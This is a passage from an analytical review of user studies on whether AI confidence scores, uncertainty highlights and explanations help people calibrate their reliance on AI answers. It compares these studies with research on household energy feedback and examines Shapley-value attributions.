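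Highlights cannot mark what is missing from an answer. In the base 7 program, deleting one highlighted "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still lacked code for a special case. Three of the nine programmers with highlights on likely edits submitted it in that state, as did five of the 21 others. The highlights therefore did not clearly cause the mistake, but they did not prevent it either. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct, which would make omissions harder to notice.

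In interviews afterwards, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the programmers a design with one score for the whole program. Most disliked it because they would still have to find the errors themselves, and one said that a low score would make them throw the code away and start again. They also found too many highlights distracting, and some suggested marking whole lines or blocks instead of tokens. Almost all rejected showing an exact percentage for each token. By contrast, most of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* preferred a percentage to a "high" or "low" label, but they were considering one number for a whole answer.

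### Marks on the words and phrases of a chatbot's answer

Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, compared marking individual words with marking whole phrases. They showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films, roughly half of which was false, beside a correct paragraph from Wikipedia. For example, the answer called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary. Word-level marking gives a low factuality score only to "documentary", while phrase-level marking gives one to the whole phrase that contains it.

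Participants first saw the answer without marks. They then saw it with three kinds of marks, each at both levels: colours from red to green on all the text, highlights on only the doubtful parts, and a number for each part. The study did not test an overall score for the answer, so it cannot show whether marking parts works better than scoring the whole.

All six designs increased trust in the AI, from 2.63 on a 7-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62, with no significant differences between them. More people preferred having phrases marked (53%) than words (27%). Of the four designs that used only colour, three made the answer's accuracy significantly easier to judge, but the designs with numbers did not.

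People trusted the AI more after seeing that half of its answer was false. This can make sense, because Do and colleagues asked about trust in the system, and a system that reliably marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that does not. The 87 people who had doubted the unmarked answer became more trusting, while the 17 who had thought it accurate became less so. Do and colleagues see this as calibration, but some of the change could be regression to the mean.

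The researchers wrote both the answer and its factuality scores, so every mark was correct. Participants rated the designs but never had to accept or reject a claim. The study therefore gives evidence about which marks people like, but little about whether marks improve their decisions.

### When marks make people too cautious

An experiment by Bo and colleagues measured reliance directly, comparing a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, word-level marks of uncertainty, and a version of the AI that withheld its direct answer. According to a summary by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the disclaimer could be effective. The marks and the withheld answers reduced overreliance, but they often slowed users down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. *When Should I Trust This?* cites what is probably the same experiment as showing that the marks also made people reject more correct answers.

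When the AI is usually right, such caution leads people to reject more right answers than wrong ones, as it does with arguments for and against an answer. If marks made people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, and the AI got 90 of 100 questions right, they would reject nine more right answers and one more wrong one.

Marking what is supported instead of what is doubtful can increase trust in wrong answers. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), language models highlighted the facts in their answers that came from the question. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers faster and more accurately, but when an answer was wrong, they tended to convince people that it was right. An answer can draw a wrong conclusion from facts in the question, so readers can mistake a highlight for verification when it only shows where a fact came from.

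### What PaperTrail did to trust and to behaviour

PaperTrail, a system by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, works with claims instead of words. It extracts claims from a set of scientific papers and from each chatbot answer, then matches the two. It shows the papers' relevant claims and the evidence for them beside the answer, using teal for claims the answer included and red for claims it left out, which highlights in the answer itself could not show.

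The 26 participants, all researchers at NASA, edited two AI drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. They could question a chatbot about four papers, using PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to source passages for the other. On a 7-point scale, their average trust in the AI was 3.68 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary links (p = 0.015).

To measure behaviour, the researchers calculated how much of each draft survived:

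reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Participants' confidence in their edited text did not differ detectably either, but they found PaperTrail harder to use.

The experiment may have missed a real change in behaviour. PaperTrail analysed the chatbot's answers, not the draft participants were editing, so they had to apply any doubts about the answers to the draft themselves. The measure also counted how much people edited, not whether they fixed errors, so correcting one false figure in a good draft would hardly affect the score. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half of the participants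 mentioned the time pressure.

### Which doubtful passages to check first

Users with little time may need help deciding what to check. Mei and colleagues asked 18 people to check a long AI answer before passing it to a teammate, using a limited number of checks. One display labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. The other, U-Lens, listed doubtful passages in order of priority, explained what was doubtful about each and suggested what to do next. With U-Lens, people checked answers more efficiently, made better choices about what to check and found the task less demanding.

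Both displays used the same model to estimate how likely a piece of text was to be correct, so the benefit probably came from how U-Lens selected and presented the doubtful passages. But U-Lens added the ranking, explanations and advice together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

Mei and colleagues also found that no single level of detail works for marking every doubt. In a preliminary study, 12 people marked what seemed doubtful to them in AI answers: dates, sentences, whole passages and sometimes the relationship between two statements. One person noticed that an answer said something was observed in 1054 but also that it was first detected in 1968. Each statement might look plausible alone, so scoring them separately could miss the contradiction.

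### Explaining the AI's uncertainty

Explaining where the uncertainty comes from can also make a score more specific. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people, in an experiment that is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Participants considered eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two passages of evidence before deciding whether to use the verdict or do more research.

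One group also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed phrases in the evidence that had raised or lowered it. A second group read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read none.

| Measure | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
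| Confidence in own decision, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Trust in the AI, from 10 to 50 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |

Neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on reliance, confidence or trust. The AI's certainty score did affect people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged about 5.9 when the score was above 50% and 5.6 when it was below. It affected reliance more, with people using 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the others. People were also slightly more confident when the AI was right.

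The score's influence did not help them, because Warren and colleagues had chosen claims on which the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Some of the difference may also have come from the claims themselves, since there were only four at each level of certainty.

The evidence passages may have made the explanations less necessary. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the other groups. The experiment therefore cannot show whether explaining uncertainty would help people who had no evidence to read.

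Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing, and an example from the paper shows why. The claim was that a windmill could never produce as much energy as people had used to build it, and the AI rated this false with 31% certainty. One piece of evidence was a headline denying that a professor had made this claim. The explanation correctly listed the headline as a reason to think the claim false, but listed the words "never generate" from the same headline as a reason to think it true. Out of context, those words seemed to support the claim.

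## Whether people use explanations when checking takes effort

Detailed explanations can calibrate trust only if people use them, and using them takes effort. In ordinary web searches, people almost never open the sources behind an AI-written summary. But in experiments with mazes, an explanation stopped people from accepting wrong answers when it made those answers much easier to check.

### How often people open a cited source

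Google shows an AI-written summary, with links to its sources, above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes browsing records that 900 American adults agreed to share. The records cover nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that people opened a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one.

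People behave very differently when an experimenter asks them to judge an answer. In Warren and colleagues' study, for example, most participants opened all the evidence. Laboratory results can therefore show how a source affects people who read it, but not how many people would read it at home.

The 1% is a share of visits, although The Decoder's headline presents it as a share of users. Someone who saw 50 summaries in a month, with a 1% chance of opening a source each time, would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of opening at least one. The 1% is therefore not comparable with the 32% of Swedish households that ever visited their energy website.

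Users sometimes have good reason not to click. Many searches have little at stake, and some users already know enough to judge the answer. Still, at this click rate, even excellent sources would help users catch few of the errors in AI summaries.

People can also read an explanation without using it to check the AI's reasoning. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, only 5% of those shown explanations said they had used them this way.

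### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. A user can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, verify it, or solve the task alone. People weigh the effort each option takes against its benefits, usually without being aware of it. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes verifying the answer take much less effort than solving the task.

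On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved little work. For instance, reading an argument about a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a user who checks always notices an error and then finds the right answer alone:

gain from checking = chance the AI is wrong × value of a right answer

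effort of checking = effort of following the explanation + chance the AI is wrong × effort of solving the task

Suppose a user has to find the way out of a maze, the AI helping them is right 80% of the time, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking the AI's answer then gains the user an average of 0.2 × 50, or 10 cents. Without an explanation, checking means solving the maze. The next table uses invented costs for the effort of checking.

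| Maze and display | Effort of checking | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, AI's answer only | 2¢ | Checks |
| Easy, path drawn on the maze | 1¢ + 0.2 × 2¢ = 1.4¢ | Checks |
| Hard, AI's answer only | 15¢ | Accepts the answer |
| Hard, path drawn on the maze | 4¢ + 0.2 × 15¢ = 7¢ | Checks |
| Hard, path described in words | 14¢ + 0.2 × 15¢ = 17¢ | Accepts the answer |

The drawn path changes the user's behaviour only in the hard maze. If a right answer were worth 1 cent, the gain from checking would fall to 0.2 cents and the user would never check. The same would happen if the AI were right 99% of the time, because the gain would be only half a cent. In either case, the user would accept all of the AI's errors and an experimenter would record 100% overreliance, even though accepting the answers would be sensible.

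The account also suggests that a confidence score and an explanation could work together, with the score showing which answers to check and the explanation making each check easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this combination. Suppose the answers scored 95% and 57.5% in the 100-answer example each come with a drawn path through a hard maze. Checking a 95% answer gains 2.5 cents and costs about 4.8 cents, so the user should accept it. Checking a 57.5% answer gains about 21 cents and costs about 10 cents, so the user should check it.

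### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who decided which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot. Participants were told whether their answers were right during practice, but not during the main test.

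Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either drawn on the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The table shows how each change affected overreliance. The estimates are apparently in log-odds, and a negative number means less overreliance.

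| Comparison | Change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of easy maze, answer only | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Drawn path instead of answer only, easy maze | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Drawn path instead of answer only, medium maze | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Drawn path instead of answer only, hard maze | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Drawn path instead of written path, medium maze | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
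| Drawn path instead of written path, hard maze | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

If the scale is log-odds, a person who would accept half of the wrong suggestions in a hard maze would accept about 15% of them with a drawn path. Drawn paths also made people's final answers more accurate in hard mazes, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

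The drawn and written paths contain the same information and differ only in how much effort they take to check. Comparing them therefore helps answer a question left open by experiments on chatbot answers, which is whether people fail to use explanations because they are hard to check or because of what they contain. The effort of checking did affect whether people used the explanations. The written path had no detectable effect compared with the answer alone, so it did not make wrong answers more persuasive either. The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the written-path group later instead of assigning people to the two formats at random.

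In another experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The blue line was in effect a perfect warning that the answer was wrong, and a system that could detect its own illegal move could correct the answer instead. The result shows that people heed an obvious warning, which a good confidence score could also provide.

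The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for a written one. They also gave up 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one, even though each credit was worth twice as much in the medium maze.

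Money can't be the only reason participants checked, because in the first three experiments they received $4 however well they did. A few said they enjoyed the mazes, which may have been reason enough to get them right.

The account is also hard to refute unless researchers measure effort separately. Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped two earlier experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages when no large effect appeared, and concluded that the passages were too easy to skim for highlighted answers to save much work. They also suggest that the written LSAT explanations used by Bansal and colleagues were too complicated, but written explanations helped Cohen and colleagues' students a great deal on the same kind of question. Both suggestions are plausible, but Vasconcelos and colleagues made them after seeing the results.

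### Designs that make people think before they accept advice

A designer can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Doctors do this with checklists and deliberate pauses, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

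In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, how much carbohydrate each suggested replacement would save and how similar its flavour was. The three forcing designs gave the same information, but only after participants clicked a button, made their own choice or waited 30 seconds, depending on the design.

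| Measure | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing designs. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had responded the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 66% with ordinary explanations and 63% with forcing designs. Forcing people to think is therefore most useful when the AI is often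 wrong or its errors do serious harm.

The AI was wrong when it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and so left it off its list. A user could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but that takes about as much work as studying the photograph without help. The cost-benefit account predicts that few people would bother.

When the AI was wrong, people performed better with designs they liked less and trusted less. This is a correlation across participants' ratings, and the average differences in trust and liking between the two kinds of design were not statistically significant. Still, a company that chose its display based on users' preferences could easily pick one that hides the AI's errors.

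People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most from forcing designs. They followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 77% without them. Among the others, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

One of the ordinary designs also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure. Adding the percentage made no detectable difference, but each participant tried only two designs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people clicked the button to see the AI's advice, which would have measured uptake directly.

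### Whether explanations can ever calibrate trust

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, count the idea that explanations calibrate trust among five false assumptions behind research on explainable AI. They argue that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence and defer to the AI even when it is wrong. They say designers should instead make users verify answers, for example by asking them "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?"

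Their main evidence that explanations increase overreliance is *To Trust or to Think*, which cannot establish it. Every group in that experiment that had an AI could also see its explanations, so there was no group that had the AI without explanations for comparison. The claim that people read explanations as a sign of competence comes from the paper's introduction, where Buçinca and colleagues summarize earlier research.

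The maze results contradict the general claim. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were shown a drawn path, even though nothing forced them to pause. If the mere presence of an explanation made people defer, written paths should have increased overreliance, but they did not.

The maze experiments do not rule out a narrower version of the claim. Afroogh and colleagues are mainly concerned with simplified accounts of complex models, written after the fact and possibly unfaithful. The path in the maze was a complete proposed solution, and a wrong path always contained a visible mistake, such as crossing a wall. A feature attribution gives users no comparable way to see an error. The experiments also measured acceptance of wrong answers, but calibrated trust requires people to accept right ones too. The gain in accuracy on hard mazes suggests that people did not simply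 become more suspicious of every answer.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that, as an alternative to explanations, experts test and certify AI systems. Patients similarly take paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although scientists don't fully understand how. Users could learn from certification how reliable a system is on average, but not which of its answers to doubt.

### Sleep specialists who welcomed detail

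People who do a task for a living may have more reason to look at detail. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who analyse overnight recordings of patients' sleep, all with at least four years' experience. They marked *arousals*, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

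Each specialist worked with two versions of an AI. One only suggested where arousals began, while the other also showed its confidence at each moment, the threshold for making a suggestion, and feature attributions for the signals behind it. In some sessions the specialists used the AI from the start, and in others they marked the recording alone and then used the AI to review their work.

On a 10-point scale, participants rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without the extra information and 8.8 with it. They rated their confidence in their own unaided work at 8.4. Six chose a medium level of detail for the explanations, two chose the highest and nobody chose "brief". They rated the continuous curve of the AI's confidence (8.5) and the feature attributions (8.4) about equally helpful, and a single confidence value for each suggestion less helpful (6.5).

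These ratings show that experts can welcome detail, but not how much they would use in a normal working day. The researchers required participants to engage with the explanations. Sessions with the detailed version took about twice as long, with a median of 36 minutes against 18 when the AI helped from the start.

It is unclear whether the detail improved their work. Kraft and colleagues report a gain of about 30% from the detailed version when specialists used it for review. They measured this by dividing the specialists' F1 score by the AI's own F1 on the same recording. F1 combines the share of marks that are right with the share of real arousals found. Without that division, the specialists' F1 was 0.59 with the detailed version and 0.52 with the simple one. The two versions were also used on different patients' recordings, which may explain part of the gap.

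Those scores used the hospital's original annotations as the standard. The AI had learned from annotations of the same kind, so specialists who copied it would have scored better. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the original annotations and the specialists' unaided marks. Against that consensus, reviewing with either version of the AI did not improve scores on average. With the AI, the specialists found about 64 of the 76 arousals instead of 51, but their false marks rose from about 56 to 90. The consensus may slightly favour unaided work because it was partly based on the same specialists' unaided marks.

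One participant, HU-5, said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Kraft and colleagues regard this as misplaced trust. Measured against the consensus, the AI had found 96% of the arousals, but only 35% of its marks were correct. HU-5 may therefore have been right about how few arousals the AI missed but overlooked its false alarms. During review, HU-5 added 99 marks, 80 of which were false according to the consensus.

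In a later session with the simple version, HU-5 looked only at the places the AI had suggested, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. HU-5's arousal count was closer to the hospital's than any other participant's in that condition, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. HU-5 had saved a great deal of effort, and the result would have given them no reason to think checking was worthwhile.

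## Where the comparison with household energy feedback holds and where it fails

The household trials count against detailed AI explanations only if four premises are true:

1. Households use and trust appliance breakdowns less than totals.
2. The detail in the breakdowns is what puts them off.
3. An explanation stands to a confidence score as an appliance breakdown stands to a total.
4. Information that people seldom use does little to calibrate their trust.

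Household energy feedback gives weak grounds for telling a designer who wants calibrated trust to show the confidence score and leave out the explanation. Households neglected detailed breakdowns of their energy use in some trials and acted on them in another, and the level of detail does not explain the difference. The comparison between explanations and breakdowns is weaker still, because a breakdown divides up a quantity that people can measure, while an explanation answers a different question from a confidence score.

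### Whether detail put households off

In California, people looked at totals on a display far more often than at breakdowns on a website, and some website users distrusted the estimates. In Germany, adding a breakdown to an app cut electricity use by 4.8%, so at least some users almost certainly paid attention to it. Households don't reliably look at totals either, since two-thirds of those in the Swedish study never opened a website that showed only totals.

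There is less evidence on trust because the German trial did not measure it. German households may also have had less reason to doubt the feedback. Their meters took much more frequent readings than those in the Californian pilot, and Gerster and colleagues cite studies in which the software detected 94% of appliance uses. But those studies did not cover the participants' own homes, and detecting that a dryer has run is easier than estimating how much electricity it used.

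The Californian trials put totals and breakdowns on different devices, so they cannot show that detail was the problem. The German trial used one app for both, and its results suggest that detail helped. Gerster and colleagues suggest that totals alone may have little effect because people still have to find out which appliance is responsible. If so, the breakdown saved them work, as the drawn path did for people in the maze experiments.

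A very fine breakdown might still put people off, but Kelly and Knottenbelt found no study that compared fine and coarse breakdowns. Coarse figures may be enough for some people, since Home Energy Analytics' users cut their electricity use with monthly figures for only five categories. But there was no control group or finer version to compare them with, so we can't tell whether more detail would have helped or hurt.

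### Measured totals and estimated scores

A meter measures a home's total electricity use, and software estimates how much each appliance used. An AI's confidence score is itself an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. The AI counterpart of a meter reading would be a record of whether the answer was right, which the user doesn't have.

The energy trials compared a simple, reliable total with detailed, unreliable information. People who preferred the total may have done so because it was reliable. If so, their preference is no reason to choose an overconfident score over an explanation that users can check.

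Meter readings can also be wrong. In the Californian blind test, Baker and colleagues found that their sensors and the utility's modified meters agreed to within 10% in only 65% of hours. Some meters recorded nothing for more than an hour while appliances were running, and some of the researchers' equipment went offline. But engineers can trace such faults because both instruments measure the same physical quantity.

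A householder can check some of the parts too, by connecting an appliance through a plug meter. This does not work for hard-wired equipment such as central air conditioning, and the meters vary in quality. The U.S. Department of Energy tested outlets that report power use against a reference meter and found that the errors differed between devices and test conditions. The residential models reported only power, so a user would have to work out the kilowatt-hours. Still, a householder with a good enough meter can measure how much electricity a refrigerator actually uses.

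### How Shapley values add up to a prediction

Of all explanations, feature attributions look most like appliance breakdowns, because their parts can add up to a total. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay a loan:

0.50 (average) + 0.25 (income) + 0.15 (job) − 0.10 (debts) = 0.80

The contributions are Shapley values, the kind of attribution that participants saw in the second income-prediction experiment. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Their method starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. The order can matter, so the method averages over all possible orders:

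Shapley value of a feature = average of (expected output after revealing it − expected output before)

In the example, the expected output is 0.70 if only income is known, 0.60 if only job is known and 0.90 if both are. Debts lower it by 0.10 whenever they appear, so only the order of income and job matters.

| Order | Income adds | Job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income before job | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
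| Job before income | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Eight features, as in the income-prediction experiments, have 40,320 possible orders, so software often uses a sample or a shortcut.

Lundberg and Lee call the adding-up property "local accuracy". It means that the explanation matches the model's output, which may still be wrong. Suppose two applicants have the same income, job and debts. The model gives both 0.80 with identical contributions, but one repays the loan and the other defaults.

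The contributions would still add up to 0.80 if the model were overconfident and only 60% of such applicants repaid their loans. Zhang and colleagues note that designers can correct poorly calibrated scores with standard statistical methods. If a designer corrected this score to 0.60, the original contributions would no longer add up to the number on the screen and would need recalculating.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, applies the method to a model of credit default. The model's average prediction was 0.53, and its prediction for one loan was 1.00. The contributions added up to the difference of 0.47, with 0.36 coming from the outstanding balance. They explain why the prediction was so far above average, but they would be the same whether or not the borrower later defaulted.

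Researchers can apply Shapley values to accuracy instead. The method in *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) divides the probability a model gives to the correct answer among its input features, then averages the results over many cases. This shows which features make the model accurate in general. But the method requires the correct answers, so it cannot show a user whether a new prediction is right.

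### Why a feature has no true share

Even for appliances, checking that the parts add up to the total is a weak test of whether each part is correct. The German app calculated "other appliances" by subtracting the itemized appliances from the total, so the parts added up even if the dryer's figure was wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, likewise call the test trivial for attribution methods that pass it by design. The more important difference is that an appliance has a true share of the total, while a feature's share depends on how the researcher defines that share.

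Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. If both inputs start at 0, each gets half the credit for the output. If the first starts at 1 and the second at 0, the second gets all the credit. Both attributions are valid because they explain the change from different starting points. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5.

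Shapley values have this problem too. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that different ways of calculating them give very different results, and that some credit features the model never uses. Suppose a model looks only at income, giving 0.80 to people with a high income and 0.20 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, but 80% of graduates do. The next table explains the prediction for a graduate with a high income.

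| How the method treats features not yet revealed | Credit to income | Credit to degree |
|---|---|---|
| Uses typical values for people like this applicant | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| Uses values from applicants chosen at random | +0.30 | 0 |

In the first row, learning that someone has a degree raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.68 because graduates usually have high incomes, so the degree gets credit even though the model ignores it. Lundberg and Lee define their values this way, but some of their approximations assume that features are unrelated, which leads to the second row. The values in each row add up to 0.30.

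Electricity use raises a similar problem only when someone asks about causes. If an oven heats the kitchen and makes the air conditioning work harder, separate meters give a definite figure for the electricity each appliance used. They do not show how much of the air conditioning's use the oven caused, which is the kind of question a feature attribution is meant to answer.

The difference affects what users can do with the parts. German households could subtract the itemized appliances from the total to learn about the rest. In the loan example, a user who discovered that the income figure was wrong could not correct the output by subtracting the income's 0.25. That would give 0.55, but the expected output without the income is 0.50, which is 0.60 for the job minus 0.10 for the debts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* warns that a Shapley value cannot show how the output would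 change if the input changed.

The attribution could still help this user. They know the income figure is wrong, so learning that income contributed most to the prediction gives them good reason to doubt the prediction. But this depends on the user's own knowledge, and someone who knew nothing about the applicant would see three plausible reasons.

Written rationales and reasoning traces resemble an appliance breakdown even less, because their sentences do not add up to a total. A closer AI counterpart is a separate confidence score for each claim in an answer. A closer energy counterpart to an explanation would be the software's evidence for an estimate, such as the size and length of the jump in power that it attributed to the dryer. Neither the Californian trials nor the German one tested whether showing this evidence helped. They varied the level of detail, whereas a score and an explanation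 differ mainly in the kind of information they give.

### Different decisions and different measures of success

Even if explanations were like breakdowns, people use the two in different circumstances.

| | Household energy feedback | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the user decides | How much to use an appliance, or whether to replace it | Whether to accept, check or reject an answer |
| How often | Similar choices every day | A new choice for each answer, often on a new subject |
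| How soon errors show | Rarely, unless someone meters the appliance | At once if code fails to run, perhaps never for a historical fact |
| What a mistake costs | Usually a little money or convenience | Anything from nothing to serious harm |
| Whether detail can persuade | A wrong figure can make people change the wrong habit | Reasons for a wrong answer can make people accept it |
| What researchers measure | Mainly electricity saved | Ideally, how often people accept right and wrong answers |

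A household may need to see an energy breakdown only occasionally, because seeing a dryer's running cost once can guide how people use it for months. An AI explanation usually concerns a single answer, so someone who reads the explanations for one answer in ten gets no direct help with the other nine. This makes low use a more serious problem for AI. But an AI explanation often appears beside the answer when the user has to decide, whereas the Californian households had to remember to visit a website.

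Persuasion is also a greater danger with AI. Households have little reason to doubt their total, and an appliance breakdown isn't meant to convince them that it is right. Many AI explanations give reasons to believe the answer, so people who read them may end up worse off than people who ignore them. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, explanations came with higher confidence but no higher accuracy. Users also may not notice when the reasons are unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Sharma and colleagues) found that when people saw only one kind of explanation, they trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

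AI users also often have their own answer to defend, whereas someone reading an electricity bill seldom has a competing measurement. In Cohen and colleagues' study, each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut students' odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

Research on energy feedback and research on trust in AI differ most in how they measure success. In Gerster and colleagues' model, accurate figures can raise electricity use as well as lower it. Judging an appliance breakdown by electricity saved is therefore like judging an AI explanation by how often people accept the answer, whether or not it is right. The energy result closest to a test of calibrated trust is the German survey of beliefs, in which only households with the breakdown got better at ranking their appliances.

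### When little-used information still matters

People cannot learn from an explanation they never read, so low uptake limits the average benefit of explanations. But reading a few can still help if a confidence score directs people to the doubtful answers. In the 100-answer example, a user who checks five answers at random will come across one error on average, compared with about two if all five are doubtful answers.

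Detail can also affect people who do not examine it. In Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, even invalid reference links raised trust, which suggests that the links reassured many people who did not check them. Detail that few people check may therefore do harm.

### What carries over from energy to AI

The Californian trials show the risk of comparing information on different displays. An experiment that put a confidence score beside each answer but hid the explanation behind a button would have the same flaw, since people might neglect the explanation only because it took an extra click. Format matters even on the same screen, as the maze experiments showed with drawn and written paths.

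Both kinds of feedback are limited by how much attention people give them, and the energy trials provide better evidence of how that attention changes over time. They lasted for weeks or months, and participation in the German trial fell considerably after the first six months. Most of the AI experiments took place in a single session with participants who were paid to look at the screen, so they provide little evidence about whether people would still read explanations after half a year.

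In both settings, a total can be correct even when its parts are wrong, such as monthly estimates for air conditioning or single claims in a chatbot's answer. In Gerster and colleagues' model, correcting a general error can expose a specific one, and the same can happen with trust in AI. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of history questions and 65% of arithmetic questions, and a user expects 65% on both. If the user learns that the AI is right 80% of the time overall and applies that figure to both subjects, their trust in its history answers becomes more accurate, but their trust in its arithmetic, which was correct, becomes 15 points too high.

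Finally, results from keen users don't generalize well to everyone else. Kelly and Knottenbelt cite an estimate that 20% of people are enthusiastic about energy monitors, close to the 16% who agreed to join the studies they reviewed. They also report that the top quarter of one group of Home Energy Analytics users cut their electricity use by 14.5%, though ranking people by how much they saved would always produce a group with large savings. In AI experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking gained most from designs that made them think before accepting advice. If only a fifth of an AI's users read its explanations, and those readers became five percentage points more accurate, the average gain across all users would be one point, but a study that recruited only readers would find a gain of five points.
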